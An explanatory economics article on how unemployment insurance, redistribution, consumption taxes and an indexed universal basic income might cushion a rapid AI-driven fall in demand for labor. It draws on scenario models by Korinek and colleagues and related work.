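# Automatic stabilizers and social insurance for a rapid fall in demand for labor caused by AI

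## The tools of social insurance and the size of the shock

Automatic stabilizers are tax and benefit rules that support incomes in a downturn without a new law. For example, a worker who loses a job owes less tax and starts receiving unemployment benefits. These rules are part of social insurance, the public programs that protect people against income losses they cannot insure privately. Hardly any private insurer covers layoffs, because many layoffs happen at once and the people most eager to buy coverage would be those who already expect to lose their jobs.

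Unemployment benefits work best in recessions, when employers stop hiring for a while and then start again. But AI could take over a large part of paid work within a few years, and some of the demand for human labor might never come back. The economist Anton Korinek has studied what taxes, benefits and transfers could do for people in that case, with Joseph Stiglitz, Megan Juelfs and other coauthors. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia, works for a company that sells the technology whose effects he studies. He is at the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set up to study the effects of AI.

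### What a benefit absorbs

Unemployment insurance (UI) pays eligible workers who lose a job a benefit for a limited time, usually in proportion to past pay. Redistribution is broader, because the government taxes some people and pays others whether or not the recipients have just lost anything. The border between the two is blurry, and Korinek and Juelfs count every transfer as social insurance. The distinction still matters here because UI starts with a job loss and then runs out, while redistribution can last as long as the gap in incomes does.

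A worker who earns $1,000 a week and pays $200 in tax has $800 to spend. If the worker loses the job and draws an untaxed benefit of $450 a week, pay falls by $1,000, but disposable income, which is income after taxes and benefits, falls by only $350. The tax and benefit rules absorb the other $650, or 65 percent of the lost pay, of which $200 is tax no longer owed and $450 is the benefit. In most US states the benefit stops after 26 weeks. Disposable income is then $800 below its original level, and the rules absorb only the $200 in tax, or 20 percent of the lost pay.

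Whether that is good enough depends on how long the shock lasts. If the shock is temporary and hiring recovers, a worker who returns to the old wage within six months has had most of the loss covered. A lasting shock permanently lowers the demand for labor. Suppose the same worker finds a new job at $700 a week and still pays 20 percent in tax. Disposable income is now $560 a week, $240 less than before, and UI pays nothing because the worker has a job. Lower taxes offset 20 percent of the $300 weekly wage loss, year after year, and the worker bears the rest.

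### Why benefits rather than interest rates

A central bank can also fight unemployment by cutting interest rates so that households and firms borrow and spend more. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June, called monetary policy a blunt instrument for a shortfall of demand that starts with labor-market disruption in particular sectors. He considers fiscal policy, meaning taxes and public spending, the best response to such disruption, partly because it leaves the central bank free to attend to the economy as a whole. A country has only one policy interest rate, so a cut deep enough to revive the hiring of paralegals would also raise demand for electricians. Employers may already struggle to find electricians, so the extra demand for their work would mostly raise prices. A government can instead direct benefits to the paralegals who lose their jobs.

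Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had reached a similar view in February for a different reason. Cook (2026) argued in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that unemployment can rise in a productivity boom even though the economy has no slack, so the usual monetary tools might not reduce it without adding to inflation. Cook suggested that education, workforce and other nonmonetary policies might be better targeted, but did not name unemployment benefits among them.

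Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, give monetary policy a larger role. In their model, AI lets firms automate more tasks, which shifts income from workers, who spend all they earn, to owners of capital, who save much of theirs. Consumption drops, firms facing weak sales invest less, and output falls even though productivity has risen. A central bank that holds the economy at full employment can turn this slump into a boom, but real wages have to fall at first, and because money wages adjust slowly, that fall comes through inflation. Later, weak consumption may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the central bank cannot cut its rate that far.

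Fornaro and Wolf also favor fiscal support, but in the form of employment subsidies and cuts in labor taxes, which make hiring cheaper as well as supporting incomes. Unemployment insurance only supports incomes. Their model has a single kind of worker, so it cannot be used to test the claim about sectors that Korinek's argument depends on. Economists with quite different starting points find the case for fiscal policy fairly strong, but their agreement is not enough to justify any particular fiscal tool.

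### From AI capability to unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute in September, uses a model of the US economy up to 2030 to estimate the size of the shock. The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. In an example from *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model, AI might help a nurse draft discharge instructions faster, take over charting vital signs and leave bathing patients to the nurse.

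The first input is capability, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by what workers earn for doing them. All of these tasks belong to cognitive occupations, defined here as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. AI does not affect the tasks of other workers, such as construction workers and electricians.

Next comes adoption. A law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without, so the model multiplies capability by the fraction of cases in which people actually use AI. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and firms use it in 40 percent of cases, so AI has a hand in 12 percent of the economy's work. The gain in overall productivity then follows from a short product:

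productivity gain ≈ labor share × capability × adoption × gain per task

If workers receive 60 percent of national income (the labor share) and the gain per task is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent, this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or roughly 3 percent.

That product doesn't depend on whether AI assists workers or replaces them, but the division of income does. A worker assisted by AI keeps the task and its pay, but when AI replaces the worker, the entire wage bill for the task goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving that prompted the switch was small. New tasks for people return some of that income to labor. Multiplying the inputs of Korinek and colleagues gives a net loss to machines of 1 percent of labor's tasks in their modest scenario, about 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one.

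Wages also depend on the supply of capital. In the middle scenario, the average wage ends up only about 2 percent above its path without AI, because capital takes time to build, so its rental price rises and its owners keep part of the productivity gain. If investors could add data centers and machines without limit at an unchanged price, the whole gain would go to workers, and the average wage would end up more than 5 percent above that path.

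The last step is job search. AI lowers the demand for cognitive workers, while a richer economy increases demand for what everyone else produces. Firms lay off cognitive workers because their pay doesn't fall fast enough to keep them all employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year pay closes only half of the gap to the level at which employers would want every cognitive worker. Those laid off must look for work mostly outside their old occupations. In normal times, search effort in the other group of occupations is 17 percent as effective as effort in one's own, and the scenarios with more disruption lower this to 8 and then 4 percent. Unemployment rises by the number of laid-off cognitive workers whom other employers have not yet hired.

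### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model three times. The scenarios are not forecasts, and they attach no probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
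| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income, relative to no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, relative to no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
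| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario would put little extra demand on UI. Even the substantial scenario, with growth faster than in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, adds less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate was just under 10 percent, but unlike in an ordinary recession, the economy grows at 15 percent a year.

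In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would if the economy had never adopted AI. Their share of GDP falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent, but GDP is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60. Almost all of the extra output therefore goes to owners of capital. Among workers, the combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss.

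In the model, the shock is both temporary and lasting, which makes it awkward to design a benefit. The cognitive jobs do not return, but the unemployment comes from how slowly people move into other work. Once everyone has moved, they all earn the same wage, which is typically higher than it would be without AI. A benefit that lasted long enough could in principle support people until they have moved.

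Twenty-six weeks may well be too short. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median respondent expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a job search in normal times. They convert such answers into the model's measure of search difficulty. In reverse, the same conversion implies a search of a little over six months in the substantial scenario and nearly thirteen in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the worker with the $450 benefit would spend about half of the search with only the 20 percent cushion.

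### How far the results depend on the assumptions

How quickly cognitive workers' wages adjust is one of the least certain numbers in the model, and it determines how the harm is split between lower pay and unemployment. Under the baseline assumption, the extreme scenario produces both. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted so slowly that half the gap remained after seven years, their pay would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent.

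UI would respond very differently in these cases. In the flexible-wage case, overall unemployment is 3.1 percent, which is below normal. Because UI pays people who lose their jobs, it would pay fewer people than usual, even though more than half the workforce would earn far less than it otherwise would have. Extra benefits that start when the unemployment rate crosses a preset trigger would never start.

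The supply of capital matters about as much. In the baseline, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grows by only 1 percent instead, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below the no-AI path rather than 9.7 percent above it, and the GDP gain is 21 percent rather than 32 percent. With unlimited capital at a constant price, the average wage gains 30 percent and GDP gains 43 percent. The labor share falls substantially in every case, to between 41 and 49 percent, so this result is more robust than the one about wages.

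The model omits business cycles, financial disruption and the feedback that Fornaro and Wolf study, in which workers who lose income spend less and so put other people out of work. Adding that feedback could make unemployment worse. The model also omits policy responses, so the income figures are for a world in which the government does nothing new. In the model, a displaced office worker who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's wage from the first day, although Korinek and colleagues cite research that found losses of 10 to 20 percent among displaced workers who got new jobs. The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the occupations that are supposed to absorb displaced workers.

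These omissions mostly make the shock look milder than it might be. However, Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, or regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

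### The labor market at the end of 2026

None of this is visible yet in the US unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in November 2026, a third of the extreme scenario's figure for 2030. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell because some 178,000 people left the labor force. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Economists interpreted the jobs data in opposite ways, and Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics took it as evidence that the country was running out of workers to hire.

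Korinek and colleagues model every displaced worker as passing through unemployment, but they acknowledge that in the past many people who changed occupations left the labor force in between. People who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed and generally cannot draw UI.

Peter McCrory, a coauthor of the scenarios and Anthropic's head of economics, found no significant AI effect when he looked for one in July. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people hand to Claude than among other workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. McCrory did find softer hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs. Labor's share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter, as Brown (2026) noted in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.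 The model starts from a conventional 60 percent, so the 53 percent figure does not mean the economy has already overshot the substantial scenario.

The November rate cannot show which of the three scenarios is occurring, because Korinek and colleagues start them all from the same mid-2026 readings of AI capability and adoption, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

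## Korinek and Stiglitz: when the winners from AI can compensate the losers

In the extreme scenario for 2030, the economy as a whole gains almost three times what the cognitive occupations lose. A government could therefore tax the winners, compensate the losers and still leave everyone better off. Economists call a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. In their 2017 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, which became a book chapter in 2019, Korinek and Stiglitz set out the conditions under which AI could be a Pareto improvement. They criticized economists for showing that progress can benefit everybody without explaining how it would.

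### Insurance that nobody can buy

If people could sign contracts before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, most would agree that those who gain from a new machine should compensate those who lose from it, for the same reason that people insure their houses. Progress would then make everybody better off, and the payments would look exactly like redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating displaced workers brings the economy closer to what a complete insurance market would have produced. They think people who oppose compensation in the name of free markets misunderstand how an ideal market would work.

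This is an argument about what people would have agreed to. An investor who already owns AI shares never signed such a contract and would lose money from a tax to pay for it. Korinek and Stiglitz think it is a mistake to judge the matter after people already own the shares, but the investor will vote and lobby on the basis of that loss.

No real market sells this insurance. A paralegal who looked for it today would face a high premium, because insurers can already see the risk. The premium would have been low only before anyone took AI seriously, when nobody could have described the event well enough to write it into a contract. The natural sellers would be the entrepreneurs who expect to gain from AI, and they know more about the technology than the buyers do. They would also have little reason to invent anything if they signed away all their gains in advance.

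Without the insurance, the outcome depends on how well redistribution and markets work. If taxes and transfers waste no output and markets otherwise work well, any technology that enlarges output can be a Pareto improvement, even if it cuts wages. If redistribution wastes enough output, workers may end up worse off however the government designs it. If markets work badly, a better technology can hurt everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression, when rising productivity drove down farm prices and incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and because they bought fewer factory goods, city workers suffered too.

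"Everyone" here means broad groups, because almost any invention harms some competitor. Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether groups large enough to matter to the economy or to politics are better off, so a policy could meet their test and still leave many individual workers poorer.

### A model in which machines are extra workers

Their simplest model has one production function:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Because the model adds H and M together, a unit of machine labor does exactly what a unit of human labor does. Competition sets the wage at F_L, the output that one more unit of labor adds, and the return on capital at F_K. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, so the payments to labor and capital use up everything the economy produces:

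(H + M) F_L + K F_K = Y

Now add a little machine labor. Output rises by F_L, which is exactly what the new machine earns. Nothing is left over, so any change in the other incomes must sum to zero:

(H + M) F_LL + K F_KL = 0

The first term is negative because the wage falls as labor becomes more plentiful. The second is positive because each building now has more labor working in it and so earns more. Owners of the old capital gain exactly what the existing labor loses.

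For example, let output be K^0.4 × L^0.6, where L is human plus machine labor, and start with 100 units of capital, 100 of human labor, and no machine labor. The economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and capital owners 40. Adding ten units of machine labor raises output to about 105.9. Workers now get 57.8, the owners of the original capital get 42.4, and 5.8 is paid for the machine labor. Taxing the owners of the original capital 2.2 and giving it to workers brings workers back to 60 and leaves those owners slightly above 40.

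Taxes usually do harm by changing what people do. But the owners have already put up their buildings, expecting a return of 40, so a tax on the unexpected extra cannot change that decision. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that this works only if the tax office can tell old capital, which earns the windfall, from new capital, which the tax would discourage. The gain must also be unexpected. An investor considering land or a power plant today because AI will need it is already counting on the higher return, and may not invest if a tax is going to take it.

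Over time, owners respond to the higher return by adding capital. If they can add it freely, the wage may return to its original level, even as labor's share of income falls toward zero. If some input is fixed, such as land, wages fall permanently and the owners of that input collect the gains. Workers can lose even if their wage is unchanged, because richer people bid up the price of housing. Compensating workers is easier when the fixed input is land, since taxing land does not reduce the amount of it.

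The winners could also be other workers, such as the electricians in the extreme scenario. Unlike a building, an electrician can respond to a tax by working less. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises the pay of workers whose skills complement it and cuts the pay of those it can replace, so compensating the second group requires taxing the first group's wages. The tax does no damage in that model, but only because people there work the same hours at any tax rate.

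### Two ways to end up without a job

In the model above, the wage falls until everyone has work. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people might become unemployed instead.

One is efficiency wages. Employers may hold pay above the level at which everyone could find a job, because people work harder when they feel fairly treated and would lose more if they were fired. If AI makes labor less valuable while owners visibly grow richer, workers may see a pay cut as unfair, and a firm may prefer to lay some of them off. This kind of unemployment can be permanent. In the extreme case, what a person can produce is worth less than the cost of living, and no employer can pay a wage that would keep that person fit to work.

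A benefit that stops after 26 weeks does little for people who are permanently unemployed. Extending it helps recipients, but it also makes workers less afraid of dismissal, so employers may have to pay even higher wages to keep them working hard, and then hire fewer people. A payment that people keep when they take a job would not narrow the gap between working and not working in the same way.

The other reason for unemployment is a slow transition, when jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones. This is the kind of unemployment in the 2026 scenarios. People may need to retrain or move, and banks rarely lend against future wages. Korinek and Stiglitz credit government spending in the Second World War with moving American farm workers into the cities and training them for factory work. A benefit can help people make this kind of move if it lasts long enough to pay for a change of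 occupation as well as the rent.

Compensation could also continue after the worker is back in a job. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a US program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Research they cite found that this wage insurance raised employment and earnings in the short run. The program has not accepted anyone who lost a job after June 2022. Extending unemployment insurance (UI) instead could delay some of the effort people put into finding work, because they search harder when their benefits are about to end.

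### Why compensation might not come

A lump-sum transfer, which does not depend on anything the recipient does, would avoid these effects on behavior. But to pay the right amount, the government would have to know what each person lost to AI. In practice it sees earnings and layoffs, which have many causes and which people can partly control. Dynan and colleagues expect it to be very hard to separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to anything else. Covering everyone who is laid off is simpler but costs more.

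In September 2017, in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz judged the distortions from redistribution "almost surely" small enough for everyone to gain from AI. By December, they could not entirely rule out that the distortions would be too large. They also suggested changing market rules where direct transfers fail. Shorter patents, for instance, would bring consumers cheaper goods sooner but slow innovation.

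Korinek and Stiglitz left the politics for others to analyze, but their remarks on it are fairly gloomy. Innovators as a group might be wise to share their gains to avoid a revolt, yet each one does better by lobbying for lower taxes. Early industrialists had a reason to support public schools because they needed educated workers, but the owners of sufficiently intelligent machines would have no such reason. Gioino (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* that Stiglitz still fears AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality. History gives some grounds for hope, but not for expecting a quick response. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, counts the welfare state and the modern income tax among past responses to big economic shifts, and notes that some came late.

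Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that when redistribution is costly, a government can also steer technology by favoring kinds that raise the demand for labor over those that replace it. A navigation app, for example, makes an inexperienced driver more useful, while a driverless car replaces the driver. The worse the safety net works, the more valuable steering is. Steering also becomes more valuable as technology begins to devalue labor, but only up to a threshold, after which the best policy shifts toward redistribution. A policy that raises total wages by a tenth gives workers an extra 6 percent of national income when labor receives 60 percent of it, but only an extra 1 percent when labor receives 10 percent.

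So steering technology can make up for a poor safety net for a while, but it becomes less effective just when people depend on the safety net most. It is also slow, and if the shock arrives within a few years, firms will mostly be using technology that already exists or is far along in development.

### Nine percent of GDP

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would need a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues compare to Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead. The researchers know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to technological change, and point out that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly received no compensation.

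The figure may be somewhat too high. It is based on total pay in cognitive occupations, so a laid-off analyst who has found other work still counts as having lost everything. But Korinek and colleagues also describe a case that leaves far less room for compensation. In this case, AI raises productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks for them, and capital is in limited supply. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers takes 84 percent of the gain. If raising and paying out each dollar destroyed more than about 19 cents of output, nothing would be left for anyone else. In the extreme scenario, that loss could reach about $1.70 per dollar before the gain was used up. Compensation is therefore much easier to afford when AI is very productive than when it replaces workers but raises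 output only modestly.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that growth makes the problem easier than the 9 percent figure suggests. Labor income as a whole holds up in the extreme scenario, and when he extended the scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required any net transfer to workers as a group. His argument is sound for the extreme scenario, even over a few years, because there is extra output to tax. It is much weaker when compensation takes 84 percent of the gain.

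Tabarrok also expects part of the adjustment to come through retirement and entry, as when an old accountant retires and a young person trains as a nurse instead. He concedes that this matters little by 2030. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, and the scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027. Even if employers replaced nobody who retired, cognitive employment would shrink by perhaps 5 percent between then and 2030. That could cover the 3.9 percent fall in the substantial scenario, but less than a quarter of the 21.5 percent fall in the extreme one.

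Tabarrok's third proposal is to move taxes from wages to consumption. If workers do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar moved saves them a dollar in wage tax and costs them 45 cents in higher prices, so they gain 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give them 2.75 percent of GDP. But Tabarrok assumes that labor's share of consumption equals its share of GDP, which he expects only in the long run. In the first few years, owners of capital are likely to save much of their new income. If workers still did 60 percent of the spending, they would gain only 40 cents on the dollar. People without jobs would pay the higher prices without saving any wage tax, and Tabarrok agrees that they would still need payments.

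The best evidence that Congress can act quickly in an emergency is from 2020, when US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP. But that is little more than a quarter of 9 percent, and the pandemic programs suffered from errors and fraud. About 30 percent of the lost wage bill in the extreme scenario is lower pay for people who keep their jobs, and unemployment insurance would not reach them. Tabarrok's other precedent, Britain's payment of roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery, went to the slaveowners, an influential group. Displaced office workers may not have similar influence.

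For a shock that lasts only a few years, the growth argument holds if AI is productive enough, and the 2020 example shows that money can be paid out quickly. Retirement and tax shifting would mostly help later.

### Taxes when wages matter less

The United States raises much of its revenue from wages, so a falling labor share makes compensation harder to finance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise:

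maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax reduces their take-home pay. With ε at an illustrative value of 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent. Governments stay well below these limits, which would require tax rates above 75 percent. In the extreme scenario, total wages hardly change, so revenue from them would stay about the same at current tax rates, while the need for transfers would rise by 9 percent of GDP.

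Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A 25 percent tax added to prices takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages or from wealth. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it does not penalize saving, because spending next year bears the same tax as spending today. They would therefore tax that return only if evasion or administrative problems limited the consumption tax. An unexpected consumption tax also falls on wealth people already hold, so it can capture part of the windfall in the 2017 model without anyone having to separate old capital from new.

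They estimate that replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a high rate, about 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, raising a further 9 percent of GDP would add another 13 or 14 percentage points.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, meaning returns above the minimum needed to attract investment. Land and radio spectrum yield such returns, and unique datasets or a monopoly in AI might too. Taxes on robots or computing hardware would discourage investment, so they would mostly save these taxes for a later stage in which AI systems own capital and keep reinvesting the proceeds. Delaying these taxes would benefit AI companies in the near term. The Brookings Institution disclosed on its page for *Public finance in the age of AI* that Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and stated that the company had no input into the analysis.

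A consumption tax collects nothing from the owner of an AI company until the owner spends their gains. Korinek and Lockwood mostly study economies that have finished adjusting, where this delay hardly matters. If demand for labor fell quickly, displaced workers would need support before much of the revenue came in, so the government would have to borrow.

Dynan and colleagues estimate how much AI would help the federal budget. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later, then model several AI scenarios with no change in policy. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt ends up 39 percentage points lower than projected. If the gains all go to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates, it is 49 points lower.

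In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year, many people lose work permanently, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Debt is again only 49 points lower, because they estimate that the government would collect 15 percent of that capital income in tax, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth. If labor had shared in the gains, debt would have been 94 points lower.

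Even these improvements may not last. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain could be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let much of that spending keep pace with GDP. Their scenarios also unfold slowly. In the most disruptive one, GDP is 35 percent higher after thirty years, a gain that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario nearly reaches by 2030. Borrowing to pay a transfer of 9 percent of GDP for five years would add roughly 45 points to the debt before interest, almost as much as AI reduces it over three decades.

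Dynan and colleagues see a case for starting small programs now, since waiting for proof could give the owners of capital time to become strong enough to block them. They also mention an alternative, a law that starts support automatically once unemployment or capital's share of income passes a preset level.

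## Korinek and Juelfs: a basic income that grows as labor's share falls

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, propose a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no test of income or work. The payment would begin early, start small and grow as labor's share of income falls. By contrast, a law that starts support once capital's share of income passes a preset level pays nothing until then.

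Korinek and Juelfs had a fairly distant future in mind. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do all human work by the early 2060s. In their worst case, the market wage no longer covers subsistence, the cost of keeping a person alive. But their payment rule doesn't depend on how quickly this happens.

### When work stops being worthwhile

In their model, a person cares about consumption and leisure:

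U = u(c − c0) + v(1 − l)

c = w × l + T

Here c is consumption, c0 is subsistence, and l is the fraction of available time the person works. Productivity, w, is what the person would produce by working all of that time. T is non-labor income, which for an individual includes government transfers, interest, rent and profits. More consumption and more leisure both make the person happier, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

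If w + T is less than c0, the person perishes, because even working all the time would not pay for subsistence. If T alone is too low but w is high enough, the person must work to survive. Once T exceeds c0, work becomes a choice, and it is worthwhile only if productivity is above a reservation wage:

reservation wage = v′(1) ÷ u′(T − c0)

The top of the fraction is the loss from giving up the first moment of leisure, and the bottom is the gain from a little more consumption. If u and v are logarithms, the reservation wage is T − c0. With c0 at 10 and T at 15, the person works only if the wage is above 5. At a wage of 8, the person works about 19 percent of the time.

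By contrast, someone with a T of only 4 works more as the wage falls. This person works 65 percent of the time at a wage of 20 and almost 88 percent at a wage of 8, and cannot survive on a wage below 6. Most Americans are closer to this case, since the median US family's net worth covers only about two years of income.

### Who would stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs then ask how a utilitarian planner would divide work and income. The planner is an imaginary authority that knows how productive everyone is, can redistribute income at no cost, and weighs everyone's well-being equally. It gives everyone the same consumption, because an extra dollar does the most good for whoever has the least. But it assigns more work to more productive people. A slow worker and a fast one with the same free time value an extra hour of leisure equally, but less output is lost when the slow worker takes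 it.

Suppose there are two people, one with a productivity of 10 and the other with 30. Subsistence is 10, preferences are logarithmic, and machine output adds to what the two produce.

| Machine output | Less productive person works | More productive person works | Consumption of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of the time | 83% | 15 |
| 20 | 0% | 67% | 20 |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 40 |

As the machines produce more, the less productive person stops working first and ends up better off than the more productive one, with the same consumption and more leisure. In *Discussion of “Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work”*, Charoenwong called this a little strange and questioned whether a utilitarian view was appropriate.

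Any other set of weights needs defending too. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that a planner who was content with US inequality would have to care 16 times as much about a person at the 90th percentile of consumption as about one at the 10th. This is because the richer person consumes four times as much, and they assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. The result makes existing inequality look hard to justify, but it doesn't establish that equal weights are right.

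The weights also determine who stops working first. In the version of the model with unequal weights, people with the lowest productivity relative to their weight stop first. A richer person who was four times as productive as a poorer one but counted 16 times as much would therefore stop first. The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* appropriately presents phasing out work only as what a utilitarian planner would do. With any positive weights, nobody needs to work for the sake of output if machines produce enough.

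### What people get from work besides pay

Many people value the structure, company or sense of purpose that a job gives them. When Korinek and Juelfs add this to the model, the planner lets people who enjoy their work continue at lower productivity. Some enjoy it so much that they should never stop, even if they produce nothing of value. Others would give up their jobs for less than their current pay. Korinek and Juelfs suspect this group is large, because Gallup found that about 65 percent of US employees were not engaged at work. This is weak evidence, because a bored employee may still value the routine and the colleagues.

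Work can also benefit other people, for instance by keeping society politically stable, and workers may underestimate how much a job benefits them. In either case people would stop working too soon, and the planner would subsidize work by an amount equal to the value they overlook. By the same reasoning, the planner might tax work when it harms others, since commuters slow each other down and some people work long hours mainly to outrank their neighbors.

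Korinek and Juelfs would make benefits depend on work only on these grounds, and they doubt governments could apply them well. People disagree about which social benefits work brings, and there may be better ways to provide them than making people take jobs. Existing programs that reward work also fail when jobs disappear. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, for example, tops up low earnings, so a worker who loses all earnings eventually loses the credit too.

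Losing a job tends to harm people's health, their families and their children's schooling, while retirement on average makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that much of the harm comes from the social meaning of being out of work, which a society could change. But most retirees had decades to prepare and many chose when to stop, unlike a 30-year-old whose occupation has just collapsed. Korinek and Juelfs accept that attitudes might take a generation to change and that governments may want to support jobs in the meantime. Korinek still listed whether work should be mandatory as an important question in his June 2026 keynote. If the shock arrives within a few years, a cash payment alone would leave much of this harm in place.

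### How transfers can raise wages

People with more non-labor income work less, which makes labor scarcer and raises wages. Korinek and Juelfs call this a multiplier effect because workers gain both the transfer and a higher wage. If output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, as in the earlier example, a transfer that leads everyone to work a tenth less raises the hourly wage by about 4.3 percent. Workers who can afford to turn a job down can also hold out for better conditions. Cutting benefits has the opposite effect, which Korinek and Juelfs think may partly explain why such cuts appeal to owners of capital.

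The effect is likely to be weakest in the occupations where workers most need it. If a firm can rent AI to do a paralegal's work at a fixed price, the paralegal's wage cannot rise above that price, however few paralegals apply. The formal result assumes that the transfer comes out of extra output, so it leaves out any harm from the taxes needed to pay for the transfer.

### The proposed payment

Korinek and Juelfs would keep today's targeted benefits for now, because these get more of the money to people who need it. They note that paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue in 2022. They would remove the work conditions from existing programs and add a modest UBI that grows with the non-labor part of national income, meaning what the country earns from capital, land and other assets:

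payment = starting payment × non-labor income now ÷ non-labor income at the start

Korinek and Juelfs's case for a universal payment gets stronger as wages become a smaller share of income. When most people need support, a government gains less from identifying who needs it. Income tests also become less reliable, because a government can observe wages more easily than income from capital.

Korinek and Juelfs describe the indexed UBI as social insurance because it pays more when a larger share of income goes to machines. It is also an automatic stabilizer in one respect, since payments rise without a new law. Unlike UI, it would reach people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and it would not run out after 26 weeks.

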